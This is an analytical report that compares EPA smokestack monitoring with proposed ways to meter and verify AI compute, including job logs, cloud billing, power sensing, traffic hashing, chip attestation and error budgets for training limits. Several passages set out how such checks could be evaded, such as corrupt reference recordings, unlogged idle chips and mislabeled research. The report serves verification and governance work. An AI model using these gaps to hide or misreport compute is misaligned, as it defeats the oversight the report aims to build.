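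The relative accuracy test is much harder to copy for chips. A crew can put a second probe into the same smoke, but nothing that leaves a chip shows how many FLOP it performed. The closest substitutes are electricity use and the size of the finished model and its training data. Electricity use gives only a rough estimate, because a chip that is moving data uses a lot of power while doing little arithmetic. It could still flag a data center whose FLOP per kilowatt-hour has changed for no obvious reason, much as the quarterly comparison of flow and output does for a smokestack. The developer would have to supply the figures for the model and its data.

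An auditor could instead rerun part of a recorded job on separate chips and compare the two counts. This method is closest to the nine paired runs, and the same statistics would apply. But the auditor would need the company's code and possibly its model, which are among its most valuable secrets, while testers who sample a plant's smoke learn hardly anything a competitor would want.

The one-sided bias test would suit a ceiling on total compute or on one training run, where a company would gain only from low readings, but not a ceiling on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. Suppose a company's true share is 16 percent and the ceiling is 15 percent. If the meters on its other work read 10 percent high, it would report 14.8 percent and appear to comply. Its meters would still pass EPA's bias test because none reads low. A regulator would have to correct both low readings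 on capabilities research and high readings on everything else.

None of these tests can establish what a job was for. A smokestack monitor can be checked against a standard cylinder of sulfur dioxide, but there is no standard sample of capabilities research to run through a compute meter. EPA notes that testers rarely know the true value in a smokestack either, and treat the reference method's result as true by agreement. A regulator could similarly have a panel of experts label a sample of jobs without seeing the company's labels, and then calculate whether the company chose safety or customer service more often than the experts did. That would catch a company that consistently skewed its labels in its own favor. It would not help with jobs on which the experts disagreed, where a company would have the most room to argue.

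## How AI compute can be metered

Nearly all the sulfur dioxide from a coal unit passes its stack monitor, so an accurate monitor also gives a complete count. A compute meter must separately show that the recorded jobs were what the company says they were and that no jobs are missing from the record. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing*, written by engineers who test equipment for this purpose, calls these two properties correctness and completeness. Most methods are much better at establishing one than the other.

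| Method | What it records | Whom an outsider must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company job logs | Chip-hours, user and purpose of each job | The company and its auditor | Usable now |
| Cloud providers' records | Chips rented, by whom and for how long | The provider | Usable now |
| Power measurements | Electricity used by a site or a chip | Whoever runs the sensor and supplies the reference data | Usable now for sites, in tests for single chips |
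| Traffic recorders and re-running | Fingerprints of the data entering and leaving servers | The guards and inspectors at the site | Bench tests |
| Functions built into chips | Operations, location, or the code that ran | The chip maker | Location checks starting, secure meters years away |

### Company job logs

Larsen and Dean's four-step plan for verified compute disclosure is the most detailed one, but they published it quickly and had little confidence in any single detail.

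The company first logs every job on its chips in one database, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the time window. For research jobs, the log also includes the owner, the code, the data, and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customer requests, it includes the customer's access key, the model, the tokens, and whether the exchange will be used for training. It also includes the transcript, unless the customer has an agreement that the company won't keep one. When staff use a model, the log links to any research jobs that the model launched. AI agents can start experiments themselves, so an auditor needs these links to trace each experiment back to a person and a purpose.

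In the second step, the company converts the chip-hours to a common unit and adds them up. It then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to separate capabilities research from everything else. It also estimates how much compute sat idle because chips were held as spares, stopped by breakdowns, or installed in new racks that had not started work. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 4 percent for other research, 19 percent for serving customers, and 4 percent for classifiers that look for misuse, while 7 percent sits idle. The other 2 percent is customer traffic that also feeds into training, which they add to the capabilities share.

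The idle figure needs as much checking as the rest. Seven percent of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had in 2025 would be about 119,000 chips. At a third of full speed, they could do 10^26 FLOP in a month. A log can't show that a chip was idle, because an unlogged job would leave the same blank.

The third step is to publish a report, perhaps every two weeks. It would give the shares, the conversion ratios between chip types, the method, the estimated error, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects from outside capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities work, the sample would have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one mislabeled project. If only 2 percent did, the chance would be 45 percent.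 Readers would still have to spot the mislabeled project from the company's own description.

Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their figures where a false statement has consequences. They would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial reports or a dedicated regulation. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures internally to avoid signing something false.

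In the fourth step, an outside auditor verifies the report. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, and they propose extra measures that they think could limit the error to about 6 percent. Anthropic may be the first to try this step, since it plans to have its outside evaluators monitor its compute allocation along with other measures.

Scientific advisers to the UN say outsiders could verify the amount and allocation of compute now or soon. That seems right if the company cooperates. Job logs are the only method that records what a job was for, so only they can supply the labels that a limit on capabilities research needs. But the company writes the logging software, installs it and decides which machines run it. An auditor can use the log to test whether its entries are correct, but needs evidence from outside the log to tell whether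 it is complete.

### Cloud providers' records

Some of the largest AI developers run mostly on rented chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. When a developer rents chips, the provider also has records of their use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing limits on compute, and put providers' records in the most mature of four categories. Providers already know how many chips of what type each customer used, for how long and how the chips were connected, because they need this information for billing and fraud detection.

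An auditor could compare these bills with the developer's log. If the log shows 60 million chip-hours in a quarter and the providers billed for 66 million, the developer has to explain the other 6 million. To hide jobs, a developer would have to leave them out of its log and also get its providers to leave them off the bill. Billing records are therefore a good check on whether the log is complete for rented chips, but they don't cover anything a developer runs in its own buildings.

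Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which each compute provider counts a customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's code, and warns when the count reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. No single provider can see the total for a customer who rents from several, so somebody would have to add up the providers' counts, and no office exists to do this.

Bills don't show what the chips were doing, but the provider's technical data give some indication. Ansari reports that classifiers using power, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. If training jobs are rare, though, many of the jobs flagged will be something else. Suppose 50 of a provider's 1,000 jobs are training runs, and the classifier is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job. It would flag 47 or 48 training runs and about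 as many other jobs, so about half of its flags would be false. The 95 percent figure also comes from customers who had no reason to disguise their work. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who do, and accuracy falls when a job is spread over several providers.

President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, also covered providers with clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, the speed of about 100,000 H100s. It had providers check the identity of foreign customers. Ansari takes this as evidence that governments can administer such reporting. But it is little evidence that the reported figures are accurate, since no government has set up an independent technical check of the compute companies report.

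### Power measurements

Electricity use is a data center's closest equivalent to smokestack emissions. Every operation uses some, and a company cannot hide that use by leaving it out of a database. A site with 10,000 H100s that draws 10 megawatts uses 7.2 million kilowatt-hours in 30 days. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, each kilowatt-hour is enough for at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, so the site can't have done more than about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP that month. It probably did about a third of that.

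An electricity meter is therefore good for detecting unreported computing. The 119,000 chips reported as idle in the earlier example would draw about 120 megawatts if they were busy, and much less if they were idle. The utility usually runs the meter, so an outsider doesn't have to trust the AI company, although a site with its own generators would need meters on those too. The upper limit on how much computing the electricity could have powered has to assume the most efficient chips on the market, so it rises as chips improve.

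A building's electricity meter shows very little about what kind of computing is done inside. Like AI training, climate models and molecular simulations keep thousands of chips busy for weeks. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify such work as AI training, and thinks regulators need one before they base decisions on power readings.

Measuring the current that flows into each chip gives far more detail. It can help distinguish training from answering questions, because training's repeated cycles of calculation and data exchange draw power in a different pattern. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify work this way if a government was trying to hide it. They were more hopeful if inspectors could see the code for a while, because that would give them correctly labeled examples to compare with later readings.

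*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a chip's supply current against a reference recording. In a November 2026 test, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained prohibited training. Its weak point is the reference recording, because if that is corrupt, the monitor can miss violations without giving any sign of a problem.

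A company that supplied its own reference recording would be like a power plant that filled its own calibration cylinders. An auditor could instead make the recording by running the declared code on a chip the auditor controls, but would need access to the code.

### Recording traffic and re-running the work

Another approach is to keep evidence of the work itself and check samples of it later. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, describes how this could work between two rival governments, using equipment that inspectors could add to existing data centers.

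Data enters and leaves a group of AI servers through optical fibers. A splitter, which is little more than two fused strands of glass, sends a copy of the light to a recorder. For each batch of data, the recorder calculates a short string of characters called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the data. The inspecting government receives only the hashes, while the company keeps the data or enough information to reproduce it.

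The inspectors can at any later time pick hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. The company brings the data to a sealed room on its own site, where computers check that the data produces the same hashes and then repeat the work. For example, if the record shows a chatbot's answer to a question, the computers run the declared model on the same question with the same settings and compare the answers. They can also check whether the model was on an approved list. If the company can't produce the data, it fails the check. If the answers differ, the company may have lied about the model, but a software or hardware fault could also be the cause.

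Inspectors don't have to repeat much of the work. If one recorded job in 1,000 were false, a random sample of 3,000 jobs would include at least one false job 95 percent of the time, whether the site had done a million jobs or a billion. Cankaya points out that a government trying to cheat in secret fails if inspectors catch it even once.

The inspectors also have to decide what a mismatch means, because a stray particle can flip a bit in a chip's memory and checking software has bugs. If they treated every mismatch as cheating, false accusations would soon destroy the agreement, but excusing them all would let a cheater always blame the equipment. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure the normal rate of faults in advance and agree on an investigation that gets more intrusive until it finds the cause. The relative accuracy test for stack monitors also allows for chance, but it uses a formula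 that everybody can calculate.

Scher and Thiergart said it would be very hard to build a data center that rival governments both trust to re-run work. Cankaya tries to avoid the need for one. Each side brings its own computers to a sealed room, both sets receive the same data, and no result leaves until their results match. Both sides need to trust only simple optical parts, which either can examine under a microscope. The design is this cautious because, according to Cankaya, arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

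The design depends on guards, cameras and inspections to ensure that all traffic passes through the recorders, which can't register data that takes another route. Cankaya would put the recorders on the links between a group of servers and the outside world. The links between the chips carry much more data and are sensitive to delay, and *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* leaves open whether splitters would work on them. The recorders could therefore miss work whose results never left the group. Cankaya suggests checking the chips' memory as an optional second source of evidence.

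Engineers have started to test the parts. Amodo tried to hash all the traffic on a link carrying 400 gigabits a second, a common speed between racks in AI data centers. With two of the hashing methods, a single server with a 32-core processor kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger. No method kept up with the smallest packets, of 64 bytes. A specialized processor on the network card, which would have saved space, reached only about 162 gigabits a second. Amodo's approach therefore works for typical traffic, but it would need about one server per link, and data centers are already installing links two to four times as fast. Programmable chips may solve this. Cankaya notes that stock-trading networks, including the German exchange's, already use recorders built from these chips, which can handle 800 gigabits a second and more.

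So far the method suits inference better than training. In the LessWrong discussion of the working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until training checks are ready. To check a training run, the developer would save snapshots of the model during the run, and an inspector would rerun the stretch between two snapshots to see whether the first leads to the second. A 90-day run with hourly snapshots has 2,160 stretches. Rerunning 20 of them would take less than 1 percent of the original compute, and if a tenth of the stretches were false, the inspector would catch at least one 88 percent of the time. Ansari lists this method among those that still need research, because it has no working prototype.

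Nearly all the proposed limits are on training or research, but checking inference can help enforce a training limit by elimination, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors confirm that 6.7 million were used to answer customers, the remaining half a million could have done at most 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposed ban on runs above 10^25 FLOP, this gap is tolerable for one month, though the same gap every month would add up to more than the limit in less than six months. Under the 10^24 limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, one month's gap is already too big. A stricter limit therefore requires metering a larger share of chip-hours and covering smaller sites.

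### Functions built into chips

A meter inside the chip would make much of this equipment unnecessary. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, data movement and power use. But engineers designed these counters for finding faults, and, like the sensors a plant uses to run its boiler, they carry no seal. The chip's owner can access them through its control software. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point but the weakest against a determined cheat, and suggests using them for domestic rules where data centers cooperate.

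Chips can also sign statements about what they are running, a process called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its control software is genuine, and on request it sends a report signed with the key, which an outsider can verify. Combined with a protected area that even the chip's owner can't look into, attestation could let a company prove that a particular program ran and gave a particular result.

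Ansari finds two problems with using attestation for large training runs. In the sources Ansari reviewed, attestation covered only jobs on a single chip, while the largest training runs use thousands. Nvidia planned to extend it. The protected areas in ordinary computer processors have also had a long series of security flaws. These areas are probably secure enough for a bank that rents space on a shared server, but a government that owns the chips and can take them to a laboratory is much harder to defend against.

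Location is the first chip-based check that companies are putting into wide use. Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence tool and will send inspectors to check sites in person (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the tool covers about 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. It also reports that the research center CSET puts the location accuracy at about 20 miles at best.

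With an error of 20 miles, the tool can distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Shanghai, but not always from one in Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia. It could help keep a register of chips up to date, but it doesn't measure how much compute they do or show who is renting them.

The more ambitious designs add a secure processor that the chip's owner can't tamper with. In one, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, the processor sits in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, monitors the chip's instructions and data, and counts its operations. If someone opens the enclosure, the processor erases its keys. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much the design would slow the chip down.

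An alternative design by Petrie spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each circuit holds an allowance of computation that runs down with use, and stops part of the chip when the allowance is gone. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The circuits would both measure computation and enforce the limit, as if a smokestack closed when its owner ran out of allowances. Under the sulfur dioxide program, plants short of allowances kept running and paid a fine.

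All of these designs require outsiders to trust the company that made the chip and whoever controls its keys. American regulators might accept Nvidia's word about American data centers, but China would have less reason to, and the United States would have similar doubts about Huawei's chips. Cankaya thinks mutual trust in advanced chips is close to impossible between rivals, and cites an experiment in which researchers hid changes in a chip that were almost undetectable even with an electron microscope. Chip makers also object to building in such controls.

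### Proving a total without showing the work

Unlike a stack tester, a compute auditor may have to look at unreleased models, research ideas and customers' conversations. Designers of compute meters therefore try to let a company prove one fact about its work while keeping the rest private.

Suppose a company has to show that capabilities research used no more than 15 percent of its chip-hours in a fortnight. Every day, it sends the regulator a hash of each entry in its log. The hashes don't reveal the entries, but if the company later alters an entry, it will no longer match its hash. At the end of the fortnight, the company loads the entries into an isolated computer running a program that both sides have inspected. The program checks each entry against its hash, adds up the chip-hours and releases only the total and the capabilities share. The regulator then picks random entries to be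 re-run in the same isolated setting and learns only whether each result matched the log.

The regulator also has to compare the total with the company's chip count multiplied by the hours in the fortnight, because the company could otherwise prove that it had correctly added up an incomplete log. The program would also rely on the company's own labels, so a reviewer would still need to read some entries to judge whether "safety research" was a fair description. Hashing can keep the entries secret from people who only need the total, but not from that reviewer.

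The isolated computer could be a protected area inside a chip, which is convenient but requires trust in the chip maker. Cankaya's sealed room requires less trust but more guards. Even in the sealed room, a dishonest inspector could leak small amounts of information by making the equipment fail at chosen moments, so the two sides would agree on a maximum number of faults. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) also describes two approaches to confidential computing that outsiders could verify.

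Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually remove the need for an isolated computer. They let one party convince another that a statement is true, such as "these entries add up to 14.2 percent", without revealing anything else, and neither party has to trust any hardware. Producing a proof takes far more computation than the original work, and researchers consider the method too inefficient for whole training runs. Proving the sum of a log is more realistic because adding up a log is a much smaller task. Cankaya keeps these proofs as a backup in case they become practical.

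Cankaya also doubts that compute totals are worth proving between rival governments. A model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, does little to show whether a government is secretly developing AI or using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. The working paper therefore calls for evidence that identifies every job. A domestic cap on capabilities research can work with much less evidence, because the law limits the total and courts can order a company to open its files. A treaty meter would have to collect the most sensitive records from the parties least willing to share them, so it would need the most elaborate privacy protection.

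### How long the instruments would take

Ansari's main finding is that the methods most needed for treaties are also the least mature. Cloud records, site-wide power monitoring, export controls and physical inspection are usable today. Secure on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training and controls built into hardware still need research. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms and about 4 more years to deploy them widely enough. If the firms began in January 2027, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

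The last stage could go faster than that at the largest companies. If OpenAI kept growing at its recent rate, chips without meters would make up only about 6 percent of its capacity two years after meters became standard in new chips. A treaty would still have to account for the old chips, since 6 percent of a very large stock could be enough to train a dangerous model.

Stack monitors took less time. The first installation deadline came three years after the 1990 law, and the last came just over four years after it. Congress took some risk, because power plants had made little use of flow monitors before the law required them, and people argued for a long time about the monitors' accuracy. But plant owners could order flow monitors and attach them to stacks that had been standing for decades. Nobody can order a secure chip meter, and one can't be added inside a chip that is already installed.

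The schedule for equipment that inspectors can add from outside is closer to the sulfur program's. Cankaya wants traffic recorders that a government could install within weeks or months, using parts already on the market. They should cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware they monitor, and ideally less than 1 percent. These are targets, because no one has yet run the whole system in a working data center. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a retrofitted secure processor would take under two years to develop, which is at the short end of Aarne and colleagues' range. Scher and Thiergart's estimate covers design and testing but not the time needed to fit the processor to millions of chips.

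Ansari also argues that the time to install chip-based meters is limited. They are feasible while a few firms make nearly all advanced chips, because a handful of governments could require them at the source. If production spreads to more countries over the next several years, meters might be ready too late to install everywhere, which is a reason to start research before anyone agrees on a limit. Harack similarly argues that investing in verification now can shape what is politically possible later, though years of carbon dioxide monitoring at American power plants did not lead to a federal cap.

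Few people do this work. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that a May meeting on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew more than 100 researchers and engineers. Makers of flow monitors knew from November 1990 that every coal plant in the program would have to buy their product. No government has promised compute meter developers any customers, which may explain the slow progress as well as any technical difficulty does.

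## Disputes over accuracy

Testers checked each flow monitor against Method 2, EPA's approved way of measuring how much gas moves up a stack. In the Acid Rain Program's first three years, utilities complained that Method 2 was inaccurate in some stacks. If they were right, a monitor could pass every test by matching a faulty reference and still report the wrong tonnage.

### The dispute over stack flow

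EPA issued Method 2 in 1971, mainly to support a test for particulates, long before allowance trading began. A tester puts a probe called a pitot tube into the stack and takes pressure readings at a series of points. One opening of the tube faces the oncoming gas and the other faces away, and the difference in pressure gives the speed of the gas. The tester averages the speeds and multiplies the average by the cross-sectional area of the stack to get the flow rate.

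This works well if the gas rises straight up at about the same speed everywhere. But gas often swirls or rises at an angle, and friction slows the gas next to the wall. Method 2 had no procedure for measuring the angle of the flow or how much the gas slowed near the wall, as EPA's *Approval of New Testing Procedures for Measurement of Stack Gas Flow Rate* explains.

In a hypothetical stack where the gas climbs at 15 degrees from the vertical and the probe registers its full speed, the tester overstates the upward flow by about 3.5 percent. If the stack is 20 feet wide, the outermost foot takes up 19 percent of the area. If the gas there moves 10 percent slower than the tester assumes, the overstatement grows by about 2 percentage points. Because of the two errors, the owner of the coal unit in the earlier example, which emits 19,900 tons a year, would have to surrender about 1,100 extra allowances.

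The bias test could make this worse. If a monitor read correctly and Method 2 read 5 percent high, the monitor would appear to read low, and the owner would have to adjust its correct readings upward. Utilities also cared about heat input, the energy in the fuel a unit burns, which EPA calculates partly from stack flow. Heat input per unit of electricity can affect electricity rates and the limits in a plant's state permit. The heat input calculated from stack flow sometimes differed from the heat input found by combustion calculations.

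EPA responded with an interlaboratory field study, in which several teams tested methods under the same conditions. Based on the results, the agency published three new methods on May 14, 1999, in *Test Methods* (1999). Method 2F uses a probe that measures swirl and tilt, Method 2G uses a simpler probe that measures only swirl, and Method 2H corrects for the slow gas near the wall. Nobody objected, and the methods took effect that July.

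The alternatives to Method 2 were optional. That made sense for stacks with straight flow, where the extra work would change the result little. But it also let owners choose whichever reference method gave the lowest figure, which is a strange rule for a market.

The actual error varied from stack to stack. *Comparison of Two U.S. Power-Plant Carbon Dioxide Emissions Data Sets* (Ackerman and Sundquist, 2008) cites a study by Placet and colleagues in which stack monitors gave a national sulfur dioxide total about 3 percent higher than fuel records did. For individual states, the monitor totals ranged from 32 percent lower to 59 percent higher, and gaps that wide probably reflect poor fuel data as well as poor flow readings. If the whole 3 percent came from overstated flow, owners surrendered about 290,000 too many allowances for every 10 million tons they reported, worth about $87 million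 at the 2004 price of $300 each.

EPA's own review of the early years found that Part 75 set no quality checks on the instruments that measured water vapor, a gap that could favor the owners. Between 5 and 10 percent of monitors needed a correction for water vapor. An error of one percentage point in moisture makes reported emissions wrong by 1 percent, according to EPA's *Acid Rain Program; Continuous Emission Monitoring Rule Revisions* (1999). The agency added tests for the moisture instruments, along with the quarterly comparison of flow and electrical output.

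The utilities had reported the error that increased the number of allowances they needed, and the agency had found one that could reduce it. A compute regulator should likewise expect AI companies to complain quickly about a meter that reads high and to have little reason to mention one that reads low.

### The 10 percent standard for flow monitors

EPA wanted flow monitors to meet the same 10 percent limit in the relative accuracy test as the other monitors. Few plants had used flow monitors before 1993, though, and it was unclear whether the devices could meet that limit. The agency tested several types in the field and concluded that they could meet a 15 percent limit immediately and would probably meet 10 percent after some refinement. It therefore set the limit at 15 percent through 1999 and 10 percent after that.

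Many commenters on the proposed rule thought the tighter limit was unattainable. In 2000 the average result for all flow monitors in the program was 3.3 percent. Schakenbach and colleagues credit the rule, which gave manufacturers and plant owners seven years to improve the technology. EPA's *Monitoring Insights* reports that relative accuracy across the program's monitors was better than required from 2017 to 2021, and either steady or improving.

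The 3.3 percent figure measures agreement with the reference method, however, and owners can adjust a monitor to match that method. EPRI, a research institute that works for the electricity industry, recommends in *A Best Practices Guideline for Understanding and Minimizing Uncertainty* (2015) that flow monitors be adjusted to within 1 percent of the reference before the official test. This is ordinary maintenance, but it means a monitor could score 3.3 percent or better even if the reference method itself read 5 percent high. Some of the improvement by 2000 may also have come from the new methods of 1999, which gave testers a better reference just before the limit tightened.

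### Comparing stack monitors with fuel records

A coal plant's carbon dioxide emissions can also be calculated from the amount and type of coal it burned, because nearly all the carbon in the coal goes up the stack. The measured carbon dioxide and sulfur dioxide figures both depend on the same flow reading, so comparing the calculated and measured carbon dioxide totals also tests the flow measurement behind the sulfur dioxide totals.

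Ackerman and Sundquist, of the US Geological Survey, compared two federal databases of power plant emissions for 2004. The Energy Information Administration calculates emissions from fuel records, while EPA's database uses stack monitors for most of the large plants. The national totals differed by only 3.5 percent, but the difference for individual plants averaged 16.9 percent across the 2,900 in both databases.

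Much of the difference had nothing to do with monitors. For example, EPA's database counted carbon dioxide from wood and other biomass as zero, and the other agency's apparently did not. Among plants that burned coal, oil or gas, the average difference was 11 percent. For the 828 of those plants that relied on stack monitors, it was 16.6 percent, and the monitored figures averaged 5.4 percent higher than the fuel records implied. Even where both agencies calculated emissions from fuel, they disagreed by an average of 5.5 percent, so the monitors can't account for all of the gap at the monitored plants.

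*Carbon dioxide emission tallies for 210 U.S. coal-fired power plants* (Quick, 2013) avoided most of these complications by studying only plants that got more than 99 percent of their fuel from coal and produced only electricity. The 210 plants generated over two-thirds of the country's coal power in 2009. On average, the monitors read 0.7 percent lower than the fuel records, but individual plants varied, with about 95 percent of them falling within 10.8 percent either way.

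Quick then tried to determine which record was wrong. Random error in the figures used to make a prediction flattens the fitted line. A regression predicting the monitors' emission rates from the fuel-based rates had a slope of 1.01, close to the 1 that accurate figures would give. The reverse regression had a slope of only 0.60, which suggests that most of the error was in the monitors' figures. Quick put the average error of the fuel calculation at 1.6 percent or more.

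The concentration monitors were unlikely to be the cause, because plants check them every day against cylinders of known gas. Even a 10 percent error in each daily check would mostly cancel out over a year, leaving an error of at most 0.8 percent in the annual total. A steady error in measuring flow doesn't cancel out, and plants can't check for one by sending a known volume of smoke up the stack.

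The old dispute also continued. Ten years after EPA approved the alternatives, plants that tested their flow monitors only with Method 2 still reported significantly more carbon dioxide than their fuel implied. Some groups of plants that used the wall correction reported significantly less. But the choice of method explained less than half of the extra variation in the monitors' figures, and Quick could not identify what caused the rest. Imprecise flow tests may be one cause, since plants have them only once or twice a year.

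Industry research also found errors of a few percent. EPRI describes a 2014 trial at a coal unit where the heat rate calculated from the monitors was uncertain by about 5 percent. It estimates that better practice could halve this, and says that neither plants nor testing companies were using several of the methods it recommends. One is to measure the stack's diameter with a laser while the unit is hot, since heat expands the stack. The stack's area depends on the square of its diameter, so a 1 percent error in the diameter causes an error of about 2 percent in the flow.

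For sulfur, these errors matter much more to a single plant than to the country. They nearly canceled out across Quick's sample, so the national total, which is what mattered for acid rain and health, was probably about right. But if the full 10.8 percent came from flow, a plant emitting 19,900 tons of sulfur dioxide could have surrendered about 2,100 allowances too many or too few.

Schakenbach and colleagues write that EPA considers stack monitors more accurate than fuel records for coal units, because coal varies in composition and many ways of measuring how much a plant burns may be inaccurate. Quick's results count against that view for annual carbon dioxide totals. EPA's case is much stronger for sulfur dioxide, because the sulfur in coal can vary a lot between shipments and only a measurement in the stack can establish how much a scrubber removes. Fuel records are therefore more useful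 for detecting bad flow readings than for replacing the monitors.

### Consistent meters and true ones

A set of meters is consistent if the same emissions give the same reading at every plant and in every year, even if that reading is wrong. It is accurate if its readings match the actual emissions.

If every stack monitor read 3 percent high, all owners would surrender 3 percent too many allowances. Trades between them would still be fair, but a cap of 8.95 million reported tons would allow only about 8.7 million real ones. If instead half the monitors read 5 percent high and the other half 5 percent low, the national total might be exactly right, but an allowance would cover about 0.95 tons at one plant and 1.05 at another. Companies would then have a reason to run the plants whose monitors read low more, and real emissions could rise above the cap.

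A tradable cap therefore depends mostly on consistent measurement. Accuracy matters only when someone compares the readings with a number from outside the metering system. Congress made such a comparison once, when it based the cap and the allocations on old estimates and fuel records but held owners to what the monitors recorded. If the monitors read 3 percent above the fuel records, the change of method tightened the cap by about 3 percent, which was small compared with the overall cut in emissions of roughly half.

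A ceiling on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research needs only consistent meters. If they all read 20 percent high, the research figure and the total rise together, so the share stays the same. Meters that read differently on different chips or kinds of job could distort the share. A ceiling on a single training run needs an accurate count, because the company has to compare its total with a fixed number in the law. Consistency would be enough if legislators had based that number on totals that developers calculated in the same way.

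### How accurate compute figures are now

The European Commission allows developers' estimates of training compute to be off by 30 percent, but this tolerance doesn't show how large the errors actually are. A regulator could find out by copying Quick's study. For each of, say, 50 finished training runs, it would collect one count based on the chips and their utilization and another based on the model's size and training data. A consistent gap between the two counts would mean that one method was biased, while differences scattered widely around zero would point to mistakes by individual developers.

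For now, disagreements about which activities count as training probably matter more than counting errors, and an accurate meter would not settle those disagreements. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* proposes seven principles for standards that companies and countries could all apply in the same way.

Instruments that detect forbidden work can also miss it or raise false alarms. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested a power monitor using 23.4 hours of readings and five ways of disguising prohibited training. In one, the operator alternated training with declared chatbot work. The monitor caught all 188 such episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If each chip at a site with 10,000 had its own monitor, that rate would mean about 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to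 establish a rate, but inspectors would clearly have to combine readings from many chips before accusing anyone.

The test also covered faults in the reference recording. When the recording left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle, which made the fault obvious. But when the operator ran training during the recording, the monitor could fail to detect hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work.

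The error in Method 2 was just as hard to notice, because monitors that matched it passed. It probably came to light partly because plants could also calculate their heat input another way. A compute regulator needs an independent second measurement from the beginning, even a crude one such as electricity bills or cloud providers' invoices. Quick suggested keeping the stack monitors' hourly detail but scaling it to match the more accurate annual total from fuel. An auditor could similarly take a company's total chip-hours from invoices and use the job log only to divide that total among jobs.

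### The claim of 6 percent

Larsen and Dean think their extra measures could hold the error in verified compute disclosure to about 6 percent, even when a slowdown puts companies under strong pressure to misreport.

The 6 percent figure is a target based on reasoning about possible attacks, since no auditor has yet run the procedure at an AI company. EPA, by contrast, had tested flow monitors in the field before it settled on 15 percent and then 10. The attacks that worry Larsen and Dean most include using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities research. They note that both can happen without deliberate deception, for example if staff gradually learn which descriptions keep a project out of the restricted category.

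The percentages in the proposal are mostly shares of a company's total compute, so an error of 6 percent probably means six percentage points. A company that reported 15 percent for capabilities research might then be using 21 percent. If the error were instead 6 percent of the reported figure, the true share would be at most about 16 percent, and few people would object.

The 6 percent has to cover both ways of cheating that Lifland describes, mislabeled work and hidden machines. Catching mislabeled work looks achievable in theory. If projects using 6 percent of the company's compute were mislabeled, they would make up about 7 percent of the compute it reported as other work. The published sample of 30 projects would include at least one mislabeled project 89 percent of the time, and two such samples would do so 99 percent of the time.

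For hidden machines, the error depends on the purchase records, invoices and electricity readings that the auditor can get from outside the company.

### How much error a limit can bear

Whether 6 percent is accurate enough depends on the limit. If 6 percent of the compute of a company the size of OpenAI in 2025 escaped the count, as in the table, that would be about 102,000 H100-equivalents. Working together at a third of full speed, they could do 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a second.

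| Limit | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Tradable yearly total | Surrender about 6 percent too few permits |
| 15 percent ceiling on capabilities research | Use about 21 percent |
| 5 percent ceiling on capabilities research | Use about 11 percent |
| Ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP | Reach the limit in about 11 months |
| Ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP | Reach the limit in less than 4 days |
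| Ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP | Reach the limit in about 8 hours |

Measurement errors do the least harm under a tradable total, because the harm grows in proportion to the error. A company whose meter reads 1 percent low needs 1 percent fewer permits. Random errors mostly average out over a year, and a company that finds in November that it has used too much can buy more permits in December.

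A ceiling on a share can tolerate an error of six points if the cut is large enough. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company starts at 66 percent, including customer traffic that feeds into training, so a true share of 21 percent would still be a cut of two-thirds. The same error would matter much more under the plan that the AI Futures Project suggested in August 2026, which leaves only 5 percent for making models more capable. With that error, the company could use 11 percent.

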